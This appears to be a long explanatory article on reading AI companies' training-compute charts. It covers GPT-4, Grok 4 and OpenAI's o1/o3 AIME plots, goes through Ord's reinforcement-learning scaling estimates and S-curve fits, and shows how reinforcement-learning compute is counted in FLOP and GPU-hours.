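Readers can't work out GPT-4's total training compute from the chart. They can't infer it from the loss, because OpenAI measured that on text from its internal codebase, which outsiders can't use to test other models. They could have calculated it if OpenAI had marked a model with known training compute, such as GPT-3, on the same axis. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* gives GPT-3's training compute as about 87,000 petaflop-hours, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing that figure by GPT-3's position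 on the axis would have given GPT-4's total.

A second chart in the report has the same compute axis but plots success at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and plotted the third easiest. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. This selection of problems, rather than the missing unit, makes the chart weaker evidence than the loss chart that performance is predictable in general.

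### Microsoft's shark, orca and whale

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared three supercomputers the company had built for OpenAI to sea animals at its Build conference in May 2024. The system that trained GPT-3 was a shark, the one that trained GPT-4 was an orca, and the one Microsoft had just deployed was a whale.

Scott's comparison to marine animals gives the order of the three systems and little more. To get a ratio, a reader has to choose a whale species and decide whether to compare length or weight. A blue whale is three or four times as long as an orca but roughly twenty times as heavy, while a humpback is only about twice as long as an orca. Scott's point was that the new system was far larger than the last, which is true at any of these ratios, but a forecaster can't calculate a growth rate from a comparison that could mean a factor of 2 or 20.

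The animals also represent machines rather than training runs, so the comparison, like a chip count, doesn't establish how much compute a run used. Even if the whale machine were exactly ten times as fast as the orca machine, a training run on it could use twice or thirty times GPT-4's compute, depending on how much of the machine OpenAI used and for how long.

Numbers on the slide might have revealed more than Microsoft wanted. Microsoft had announced in 2020 that its first supercomputer for OpenAI, shown on the slide as a shark, had 10,000 GPUs. If the slide had set the shark to 1 and given the orca as a multiple, outsiders could have made a fair estimate of the size of the machine behind GPT-4. OpenAI had declined to describe its hardware about a year earlier.

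### Grok 4: what "10x" and "100x" referred to

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. A slide in the launch livestream showed the compute of successive Grok models as bars, with white for pretraining and orange for reinforcement learning. The slide had no labels on the y-axis. xAI's staff and its website also gave several multiples, and the wording varied:

- Musk said that xAI had increased training by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4. "It's 100 times more training than Grok 2," he added, as quoted by Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*.
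- Tony Wu, a research scientist at xAI, followed Musk and separated two types of training compute. Pretraining had grown from Grok 2 to Grok 3, and reinforcement learning from Grok 3 to Grok 4.
- Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, said that xAI had put all 200,000 GPUs of its Colossus cluster into reinforcement learning. An error-prone machine transcript of the event, *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), has Ba describing this as ten times more compute than "any of the models out there".
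- The slide itself gave the tenfold increase as growth in reinforcement learning compute since Grok 3's reasoning model, according to Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*.
- xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the written announcement, describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", on "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". It doesn't specify by whom.

"Ten times" was therefore a comparison with Grok 3's reinforcement learning in one place and with that of rival companies in another. Both can be true only if Grok 3's reinforcement learning had already matched the largest rival's, and Ba had no public figure for rivals to use. News reports differed in the same way. The Information compared Grok 4's reinforcement learning with Grok 3's, while Buntz compared it with that of rivals. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, from the education company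 DeepLearning.AI, made the much larger claim that Grok 4's training as a whole had used more than ten times the processing power of the previous version's.

### Can the multiples hold together?

Musk's 100 is the product of two tenfold increases. By Wu's account, though, the first was in pretraining and the second was in reinforcement learning, and multiples of different phases can't simply be multiplied. The growth in the total is an average of the two phases' multiples, weighted by each phase's share of the old total:

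growth in total = (pretraining share × pretraining multiple) + (RL share × RL multiple)

Suppose that Grok 3's pretraining used ten times as much compute as Grok 2's (DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 3 Scales Up* gives the multiple as at least ten). Suppose also that Grok 2 had negligible reinforcement learning, and that Grok 4 used the same amount of pretraining compute as Grok 3 but ten times as much for reinforcement learning. The only unknown left is how much compute Grok 3 used for reinforcement learning.

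| Grok 3's RL, relative to its pretraining | Grok 4's RL, relative to its pretraining | Grok 4's total ÷ Grok 3's | Grok 4's total ÷ Grok 2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 | 20 |
| 90% | 900% | 5.3 | 100 |

The middle row assumes that Grok 4's two phases used equal compute, as the bars seem to show. Grok 4 would then have used 20 times as much compute as Grok 2, which is a fifth of Musk's figure, and less than twice as much as Grok 3. To reach Musk's figure of 100 times, Grok 4 would have needed nine times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and the orange part of its bar would be nine times the size of the white part. Even then, total compute would have grown only about fivefold from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

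Under these assumptions, the equal bars, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning and the hundredfold total can't all be literally true. It seems more likely that Musk was multiplying two real tenfold increases in an informal summary, and that Wu's clarification a moment later is the better guide to what xAI did. The hundredfold figure could instead include better methods, since xAI also reports a sixfold gain in the compute efficiency of its training. If the reinforcement learning in the middle row counted six times, the total would be 70 times Grok 2's, which a speaker might round to two orders of magnitude. But the written announcement lists the efficiency gain separately from the compute, and Musk didn't mention it when he gave the figure.

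### Were the bars a measurement?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about AI training, reproduced the slide with a caption pointing out the missing labels and wrote that readers should not take the plot as precise. Lambert also worried about what people would infer from it, and argued that the slide would not show that reinforcement learning was running out of room to improve models, even if Grok 4 had exactly the same pretraining compute as Grok 3 and an equal amount of reinforcement learning on top.

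Others treated the bars as accurate. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, states as fact that xAI had used equal compute for the two phases, "a first in the industry". Ord writes more cautiously that the chart suggests this, but then uses that reading in an argument about how much further reinforcement learning can grow.

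Equal bars mean equal amounts if the axis is linear, starts at zero and follows measured values. xAI has confirmed none of these conditions, and its own multiples conflict with the bars. Its phrase "at pretraining scale" gives some support to the reading that the amounts were equal, though it could also describe the size of the cluster. It is safe to conclude from the slide and the statements together that reinforcement learning had become a large part of Grok 4's training, but not that it made up exactly half.

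Even if the chart had been drawn from measured data, it would not have shown which unit the bars were in, such as GPU-hours or FLOP. Chip utilisation is usually lower during reinforcement learning than during pretraining, because the model has to generate its rollouts. If utilisation was a third as high, equal bars in GPU-hours would mean that reinforcement learning took a third as many FLOP as pretraining. TBPN Digest's word "spending" would fit GPU-hours, since a company pays for a chip whether or not it is busy, but "compute" normally suggests operations.

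The ambiguity also affects estimates of Grok 4's total training compute. Epoch AI, which describes xAI's public statements as "often vague", estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI scaled it up. At the BF16 peak used for DeepSeek-V3, that many hours would allow 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's separate figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore implies a utilisation of 57%. This is above the 30 to 50% it considers usual, even though heavy reinforcement learning should have lowered utilisation. Some use of FP8 or an error in either figure could explain the difference, but the slide doesn't contain enough information to determine which.

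### Reasons for leaving out the units

The GPT-4 report cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as OpenAI's reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

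Withholding the total makes commercial sense because a rival who knew it could roughly estimate the cost and, by guessing either the active parameters or the tokens, use the 6-FLOP rule to calculate the other. The safety reason is stronger for the training method than for the total, because nobody can work out how to build the model from a single FLOP figure. OpenAI doesn't say which reason applies to which item on the list, so it isn't clear how much weight it gave safety when it withheld compute. xAI's announcement gives no reason.

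Neither reason applies to most of what was missing from the Grok 4 slide. A company can add all of the following to a chart without revealing a total:

- whether the axis is linear or log, and where it starts;
- the factor between ticks, if it is log;
- the quantity, such as FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars;
- the training phases that each bar covers, and whether a model's bar includes the base model it was built on;
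- whether the heights are measured, rounded or only illustrative.

xAI could also have normalised the axis. With Grok 2's pretraining set to 1, it could have printed 10 on Grok 3's white bar and a number on each orange one, and viewers could have checked the hundredfold claim by adding. OpenAI's later version of the o1 chart, with relative numbers on the compute axis, shows that a company can do this for a model whose total it keeps secret.

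Printed ratios would still have shown rivals how xAI divided its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which was useful to know in July 2025. Rounding each value to the nearest factor of two or three would have made the split less precise while still distinguishing a total of 20 from one of 100. A company that wants to protect its totals also has to choose the reference carefully and leave any model whose compute outsiders already know well off the chart.

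## How should a chart of scores against training compute be read?

Since 2024, some companies have plotted training compute against a test score instead of against their earlier models. Even if the compute axis has no unit, readers can use such a chart to estimate how many points the score rises with each tenfold increase in compute. To use that rate in a forecast, they also need to know which compute the company counted and how far the trend is likely to continue.

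### What OpenAI labelled on the o1 and o3 charts

The best-known example is the chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which accompanied the September 2024 announcement of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Both panels of the chart show o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Accuracy here is pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right with one attempt at each. One panel plots accuracy against training compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, which a model uses to answer and which OpenAI calls "test-time compute". OpenAI marked both horizontal axes as log scales but left out the numbers and the unit.

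The finished model's place on the chart is also unclear. Ord reads the training panel as ending at about 66% and the inference panel at about 80%, while OpenAI reports 74% for o1 with a single attempt. The same model scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. The score therefore depends on how much compute the model was allowed to use during the test, and the training panel doesn't show that amount.

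OpenAI showed the o3 chart in a livestream on 16 April 2025. It again plots AIME scores against training compute, with o1 and o3 on one log axis. On the chart, o1's training spans three factors of ten and o3's spans one more, so the final o3 had ten times the compute of the final o1. But OpenAI didn't specify on the axis which training phases the compute covered, and Epoch AI notes that the presenters explained nothing beyond what the graph showed.

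### Does the o3 axis show reinforcement learning compute?

Epoch AI concludes that it probably does, and argues mainly by ruling out the alternative, total training compute.

If the axis showed total compute, the earliest o1 point, which scores about 25%, would represent a model trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's total. Epoch AI thinks a model trained with so little compute would do very badly on AIME, which was difficult for leading models until late 2024. For illustration, if o3's total was 10^26 FLOP, the early o1 model would have used 10^22, about a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute. Even if o3's total was 10^27, the early o1 model would have used less than GPT-3. GPT-4o, a much later model than GPT-3, solved only 12% of the 2024 exam. A small model can do better than its compute suggests if it learns from a stronger one, so this argument is strong but not conclusive. Epoch AI makes a similar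 allowance for smaller, more efficient models.

Epoch AI's other reason is that a total would include pretraining. To spread o1's points over a factor of 1,000, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing, which makes little sense. This argument is close to conclusive, because once pretraining is complete, the total can grow 1,000-fold only if reinforcement learning uses 999 times as much compute as pretraining did. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending on reinforcement learning was still small at every company. If reinforcement learning had used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, all of o1's points would lie between 1 and 1.1 times the pretraining compute, a range that covers 4% of the distance between one power of ten and the next on a logarithmic axis.

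Ruling out the total doesn't establish what the axis does show, and here OpenAI's own wording is better evidence than the scores:

- The o1 announcement explains "train-time compute" as more reinforcement learning.
- *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a later OpenAI paper about o1, attributes the gain in mathematics to "additional RL training" and additional test-time compute.
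- When OpenAI (2025) announced o3, it reported "an additional order of magnitude" of training compute in a passage headed "Continuing to scale reinforcement learning".

It is therefore fairly certain that the chart covers the reinforcement learning phase, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it is unclear what OpenAI counted within it. The unit could be FLOP or GPU-hours, and the count may include abandoned runs or earlier fine-tuning. The chart supports the claim that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1 by OpenAI's own measure, but it gives no total for either model.

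### What a straight line costs

On both OpenAI charts the points lie roughly on a straight line. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, explained in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) why this can make progress look better than it is. Most people know log scales from charts such as Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential progress. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that compute must grow exponentially to keep raising the score by the same amount.

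Ord reads the o1 training panel as showing the score rise from about 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in compute. On a 15-question exam, that is an increase from about 5 correct answers to 10.

| Average number of questions solved | RL compute, relative to the start | Compute added for the latest question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 40 | 24 |
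| 10 | 100 | 60 |

The tenth question took 40 times as much additional compute as the sixth, although each is the same distance up the chart.

Ord calls an exponential rise in required compute the signature of brute force. He compares o1's inference panel with an experiment in which researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Those results also looked like a straight line between about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this, but the straight line is not evidence that it does. A steeper line or a higher plateau would be a more convincing sign of a better method. If the line has only moved to the left, every score takes less compute by the same factor.

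Each further gain takes increasing amounts of compute in pretraining as well as in reinforcement learning, a comparison OpenAI made when it released o3. But a given result also gets cheaper over time. Ord's essay uses Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed about threefold a year and that the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, for a combined factor of about four. At that rate, a company with a constant budget gets the equivalent of ten times as much compute every 20 months. If the estimates apply to reinforcement learning, the o1 line would rise by 16 or 17 points in that time without any extra spending.

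### How much reinforcement learning equals how much inference?

Because the two o1 panels share a vertical axis, and both cover a factor of 100, Ord could compare their slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took o1 from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute gave 33 points, or about 16 for each factor of ten. Ord treats the training slope as half the inference slope, which means that training needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain:

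- 10 times the reinforcement learning buys what 3 times the inference does;
- 10,000 times the reinforcement learning buys what 100 times the inference does.

The o3 chart is roughly consistent with this. Ord reads it as rising from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000 in compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The figure of 10,000 is still a round number, since going from 20% to 80% would take a factor of about 4,000 at the o1 panel's slope and about 7,000 at the o3 chart's.

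Ord also compares the released models on a chart of score against tokens used. There, o3 matches o1's score with about a third of the tokens, which is what the rule predicts for ten times the reinforcement learning. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but Ord has no figure for how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, so that comparison can't be used to test the rule.

Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute helps about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Combining this with his own rule, Ord estimates that a gain like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He calls this an educated guess, and it is sensitive to the slopes. Using the values above instead of exactly one half gives a factor between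 about 300,000 and 700,000.

All of these comparisons are between ratios. A commenter on the LessWrong post *o1 a technical primer* pointed out that the two o1 panels probably cover very different absolute amounts of compute, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but not on each answer. Tripling inference compute may therefore cost more or less than multiplying training compute by 10, depending on how many answers the company expects to sell.

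### Objections to Ord's estimate

Ord posted the essay on two discussion forums in October 2025 as *How Well Does RL Scale?*, and readers raised several problems.

The rule that 10,000 times the reinforcement learning is worth 100 times the inference describes small changes to models that already reason well. It doesn't imply that a company could replace all of one kind of compute with the other. One reader took it literally and inferred that a model with no such training should match Grok 4 when given 100 times as long to think. This seems implausible, and Ord didn't defend it. He agreed that reinforcement learning also makes longer reasoning useful in the first place. In his own example from Anthropic's models, the reasoning model could make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times as long as the base model's.

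Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. The evidence is thin, consisting of two charts from one company, both about one exam. Ord acknowledges that OpenAI hasn't published such curves for other benchmarks and that its competitors treat theirs as confidential. He argues that no competitor can be scaling much better, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's. But equally good models could come from different amounts of reinforcement learning, so his argument adds little evidence.

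Ord's main point about falling costs is that a company pays for inference every time someone uses the model, so it can't spread that cost over more users as it can with training. This is compatible with Epoch AI's objection, because a particular score can become cheap to achieve within a year or two while the best score available at any moment remains expensive.

Another reader objected that comparisons between released models mix different base models, training methods and test settings. The objection weakens the comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5 more than it weakens the evidence from the slope within the o1 panel.

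In the same discussion, Ord suggested that the factor of two may arise because rollouts tend to get longer as training goes on, so each step uses more compute. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. A score that rises steadily with the logarithm of steps would then rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute. If this explanation is right, a developer could raise the slope for training by keeping rollouts short.

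### The S-shaped alternative

No score can follow a straight line past 100%, so every such line is part of a longer curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted that curve in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Their formula is:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B, the efficiency, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

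The team tested the formula by fitting it to the early part of a run and then letting the run continue. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unsettled first 1,500, and got a ceiling of 64.5%. Training went on to 100,000 GPU-hours and followed the predicted curve closely. A fit to the whole run gives a ceiling of 65.5%, within the 2-point margin the team estimated from three repeated runs. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

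A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same stretch of the 8-billion-parameter run, it gave a ceiling of 100%. When the team left out everything before 5,000 hours, the estimated ceiling fell to 74%.

These predictions are good, but they extend only a short distance. The longer run reached twice the fitted compute in one case and less than three times in the other, while people often extend lines on release charts by factors of 10 or 100. The scores also came from 1,000 problems held back from the training dataset, and such scores are easier to predict than scores on an outside exam. The method also requires a stable run. The team's initial recipe became unstable after about 3,500 hours, and no curve fitted before that point would have predicted it.

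The study also gives a reason not to rank methods by their early slopes. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of one recipe from 52% to 61%. A method with a steep early line in a company's chart could therefore end up scoring lower than one that improves more slowly at first.

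The efficiency B also depends on the unit used for compute. Khatri and colleagues measured it in GPU-hours, and one change raised B considerably by reducing the time the chips sat idle. Much of that improvement would disappear if the axis were in FLOP.

### Why a short stretch looks straight

The formula can reproduce Ord's reading of the o1 training panel almost exactly. The table below compares a straight line with two S-curves that start at zero with no compute and pass through 33% and 67% at the ends of the hundredfold range. One S-curve has a ceiling of 100% (B = 0.3, with C_mid at 10 times the first point), and the other has a ceiling of 80% (B = 0.42, with C_mid at 2.2 times the first point).

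| RL compute, relative to the first point | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling 100% | S-curve, ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 100 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 80% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 89% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 117% | 94% | 79% |

Over the range on the chart, the curve with the higher ceiling stays within about a quarter of a point of the line, and the other curve stays within about two and a half points, which is less than half a question on a 15-question exam. Nobody could tell the three apart from a handful of slightly scattered data points. With another hundredfold increase in compute, their predictions span 22 points.

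Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found the same with real models. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The other model levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better. Predictions generally held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning.

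The o1 and o3 lines still stay straight over a surprisingly wide range of compute. At the efficiency Khatri and colleagues measured, about 1.7, a model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain when compute increases fivefold. OpenAI's points roughly follow a straight line while compute increases by a factor of 100 for o1, and 10,000 for o1 and o3 together. One possible explanation is that the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, while OpenAI may have improved both along the way. In that case, the line partly reflects OpenAI's research progress, and compute alone wouldn't have produced it.

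### The exam and the points

AIME suited OpenAI's purpose in 2024 because GPT-4o's low score left plenty of room for improvement. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks like AIME, where a program can check the answers. A similar line for legal writing or scientific judgement might have a very different slope or be flat.

The o3 chart ends at about 88%, and if the line continued at the same slope, it would reach 100% after a further sixfold increase in compute. On the 2025 exam, o3 scored 98.4% and the smaller o4-mini 99.5% when they could run Python code. OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, and described the benchmark as nearly saturated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools*. Near the top of the scale, a model that halves its error rate from 2% to 1% gains only one point, so a chart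 can flatten while the model is still improving. The ceiling in the 8-billion-parameter run, by contrast, was around 65%, far below a perfect score, and more compute with the same method would not have raised it.

Readers also need to know whether the points are stages of one training run or separate models. The o1 panel's title refers to accuracy "during training", which suggests that the points are saved versions from one run. The o3 chart joins two models, so any change in base model or method between them adds to the apparent effect of compute.

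A smooth curve doesn't always come from a single training run. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) opens with a chart of AIME 2025 scores during reinforcement learning, smoothed over three neighbouring saved versions of the model, and describes the improvement as log-linear over thousands of steps. A more detailed chart later in the report, of a kind few companies publish, shows that the curve joins several runs. When a run collapsed, or a better base model became available, the team fine-tuned a base model on successful rollouts from the earlier training and resumed from there. They also raised the maximum rollout length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the later steps could use far more compute than the early ones. The curve accurately records the project's progress, but it doesn't show how one model's scores would change with more compute.

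### Muse Spark, read the same way

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, its first model from a rebuilt training system. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes two plots of scores against reinforcement learning compute. Because Meta names the training phase, readers don't need an argument like Epoch AI's to identify it. The difficulty is that the compute is "measured in steps".

A step is one round of updates to the model's parameters, and the FLOP it uses depends on how many rollouts the model generates and how long they are. Meta reports that on some tests, including AIME, Muse Spark at first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens because of a penalty on thinking time, and then began to think longer again. If the training rollouts followed the same pattern, the FLOP per step rose, fell and rose again. Scores that form a straight line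 when plotted against steps could then form a wavy line when plotted against FLOP.

The slope could change as well. Suppose a score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in steps. If rollouts stay the same length, it also rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If rollouts lengthen in proportion to the number of steps, it rises only 5 points, for the reason Ord gave. Nobody can compare Muse Spark's slope with o1's without knowing how long its rollouts were.

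The meaning of the scores also depends on which tasks were tested. The plot that Meta calls log-linear shows performance on the training data, where a model may improve partly by learning those particular problems. Meta's other plot uses tasks that Muse Spark had not seen in training, so it is better evidence of general improvement. Meta describes the improvement in this second plot as smooth and predictable, but doesn't call it log-linear.

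On the training data, Meta plots pass@1 and pass@16, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Since both rise, Meta concludes that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. Sixteen attempts are a fairly weak test of variety, because a problem that the model solves 10% of the time counts as solved in 81% of such tests. Pass@16 therefore reveals little about approaches that succeed once in several hundred attempts. Cheng and colleagues gave their models 1,024 attempts and often found that reinforcement learning had reduced the share of problems solved, especially in mathematics, even though pass@1 had gone up.

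Meta doesn't say whether the points come from a single uninterrupted run or estimate a ceiling. It could have made the chart much more informative by adding the average rollout length at each point, or by replacing steps with compute relative to the first point.

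## How is reinforcement learning compute counted?

A figure for "RL compute" depends on which steps a company counts and whether it counts operations or chip time. Generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the parameters each take a different number of FLOP per token, and chips do some of these steps far less efficiently than others. A reader therefore can't estimate RL compute with a single rule, the way they can for pretraining, where every token goes through the same forward and backward pass.

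### One step, part by part

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a four-module system for training DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The FLOP counts below are calculated from the passes each module makes.

| Job | What happens | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The model writes several rollouts for each task | 2 per active parameter |
| Model-based checks | A reward model or a reference model reads each rollout | 2 per active parameter of the model that reads |
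| Rule-based scoring | A program runs tests or compares answers | Practically none on the GPUs |
| Update | The training software runs a forward and a backward pass on the rollouts | 6 per active parameter |

A reference model is usually an earlier copy of the model in training. The software compares the two and penalises the new version for drifting too far from the old one. Generation and update together take 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, and running a reference model of the same size raises the total to 10.

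Developers typically run generation and training in separate software, as NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision* explains. The training software then has to repeat the forward pass, because the backward pass needs intermediate results that the generation software doesn't keep. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* leaves out this repeated pass and treats the one made during generation as the update's forward pass, so its count is 2 FLOP per parameter per token lower. If a rollout is used for several updates, each additional update takes another 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

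Long rollouts add computation for attention, which the figures of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and 6 for training leave out. The amount depends on the model's design. Epoch AI estimates that attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters once the preceding text reaches about 5,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3, but about 50,000 in Llama 3 70B. For R1's training, it assumed an average length of 4,000 tokens, at which generation took about 4 FLOP per active parameter per token instead of 2. The Chinese company MiniMax designed its open reasoning model M1 to avoid most of this added computation. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) puts the FLOP for generating 100,000 tokens at about a quarter of R1's, although M1 has more active parameters.

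Developers also discard some rollouts. DeepSeek's method groups the rollouts for each task and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. If every rollout in a group succeeds, or every one fails, the scores are all zero and the group provides no signal for improving the model. MiniMax used dynamic sampling, which drops such groups before the update. Generating a dropped rollout still takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a quarter of the total for a rollout that is used.

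### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, on 100,000 tasks. The model makes 16 rollouts for each task, and they average 10,000 tokens. These are illustrative values, not any company's. They give 1.6 million rollouts and 16 billion tokens. Leaving out attention and any other models:

generation: 2 × 37 billion × 16 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

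update: 6 × 37 billion × 16 billion ≈ 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP

If the company uses H800 chips and achieves 35% of their BF16 peak in the update, as in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, but only 5% in generation, then generation takes about 6,600 GPU-hours and the update about 2,800. These figures use the usual conversion from FLOP to GPU-hours, which Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* also uses. Generation therefore accounts for 70% of the GPU-hours, although it is only a quarter of the FLOP.

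The split moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Total FLOP | Total GPU-hours | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 × 10^21 | 9,500 | 25% | 70% |
| A reference model of the same size, at 35% utilisation | 5.9 × 10^21 | 10,400 | 20% | 64% |
| Half the rollouts dropped before the update | 3.0 × 10^21 | 8,100 | 40% | 82% |
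| 15% utilisation in generation | 4.7 × 10^21 | 5,100 | 25% | 44% |

In the last row, better engineering cuts the GPU-hours almost in half while the FLOP stay the same. A company that reported its RL compute in GPU-hours would seem to have scaled back its training.

Overall utilisation in the unchanged example is 14%, so an outsider who assumed the 30 to 50% typical of pretraining would overestimate the FLOP by a factor of two to four.

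### Why generation uses so little of a chip

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from its memory. *EfficientRollout* (2026) uses a simple approximation in which the time for a token is whichever is longer, the time to move the data or the time to do the arithmetic:

time ≈ max(bytes to read ÷ memory speed, FLOP ÷ arithmetic speed)

An H800 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it takes 11 milliseconds to read the parameters of a dense 37-billion-parameter model stored at one byte each. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so a chip working on a single rollout would use under 1% of its arithmetic capacity. If it works on 100 rollouts at once, each pass through the parameters produces 100 tokens, and utilisation could rise to nearly 70%. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, said on the Dwarkesh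 Podcast that serving a model without such batching can cost a thousand times as much.

Two things limit the gain. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few experts, but a large batch uses nearly all of them, so the chips have to read nearly all the parameters. Each rollout also has its own KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens and grows with the rollout's length, and the chips have to read each cache separately. NVIDIA reports that with long outputs, this cache and attention often dominate rollout time.

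Rollouts also finish at different times. *RollPacker* (2025) found that three-quarters of a 14-billion-parameter model's responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. Chips that finished early sat idle until the whole batch was done. *JigsawRL* (2026) describes GPUs also sitting idle during tool calls, while a search or a program runs on ordinary processors or a remote service.

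Measurements of the share of a step spent on generation vary widely. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. *RollPacker* and *EfficientRollout* both report about 70%. Gholipour's *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports the lowest shares, 49% using response lengths from a commercial service's records and 58% after lengthening them. The 70% in the worked example is within this range, but a reader can't apply it to an undisclosed run with much confidence.

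Many newer systems work asynchronously, generating new rollouts while the update runs. This reduces waiting, but reading the parameters still takes just as long.

### What a stated utilisation covers

A company's published utilisation figure may cover only part of the work. The popular open-source training software veRL reports utilisation for the update alone. *Planner-R1* (2025) calculated training FLOP from that figure, and acknowledges that the total excludes generation and the reference model. In the worked example, the same method would miss a quarter of the FLOP and 70% of the GPU-hours. *ThunderSync* (2026) counts the time for the whole step, including the wait for rollouts, but only the update's FLOP and chips. Because definitions differ, two groups could publish quite different percentages for identical training.

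"GPU utilisation" is different again. In monitoring tools, it usually means the share of time a chip is busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that this can stay high when the chip is mostly moving data and doing little arithmetic. Utilisation measured against a chip's peak also depends on the number format, as it did for DeepSeek-V3. In NVIDIA's tests, switching to FP8 made training at least 15% faster, but a run at 5% utilisation would appear to fall to about 3% when measured against the higher FP8 peak.

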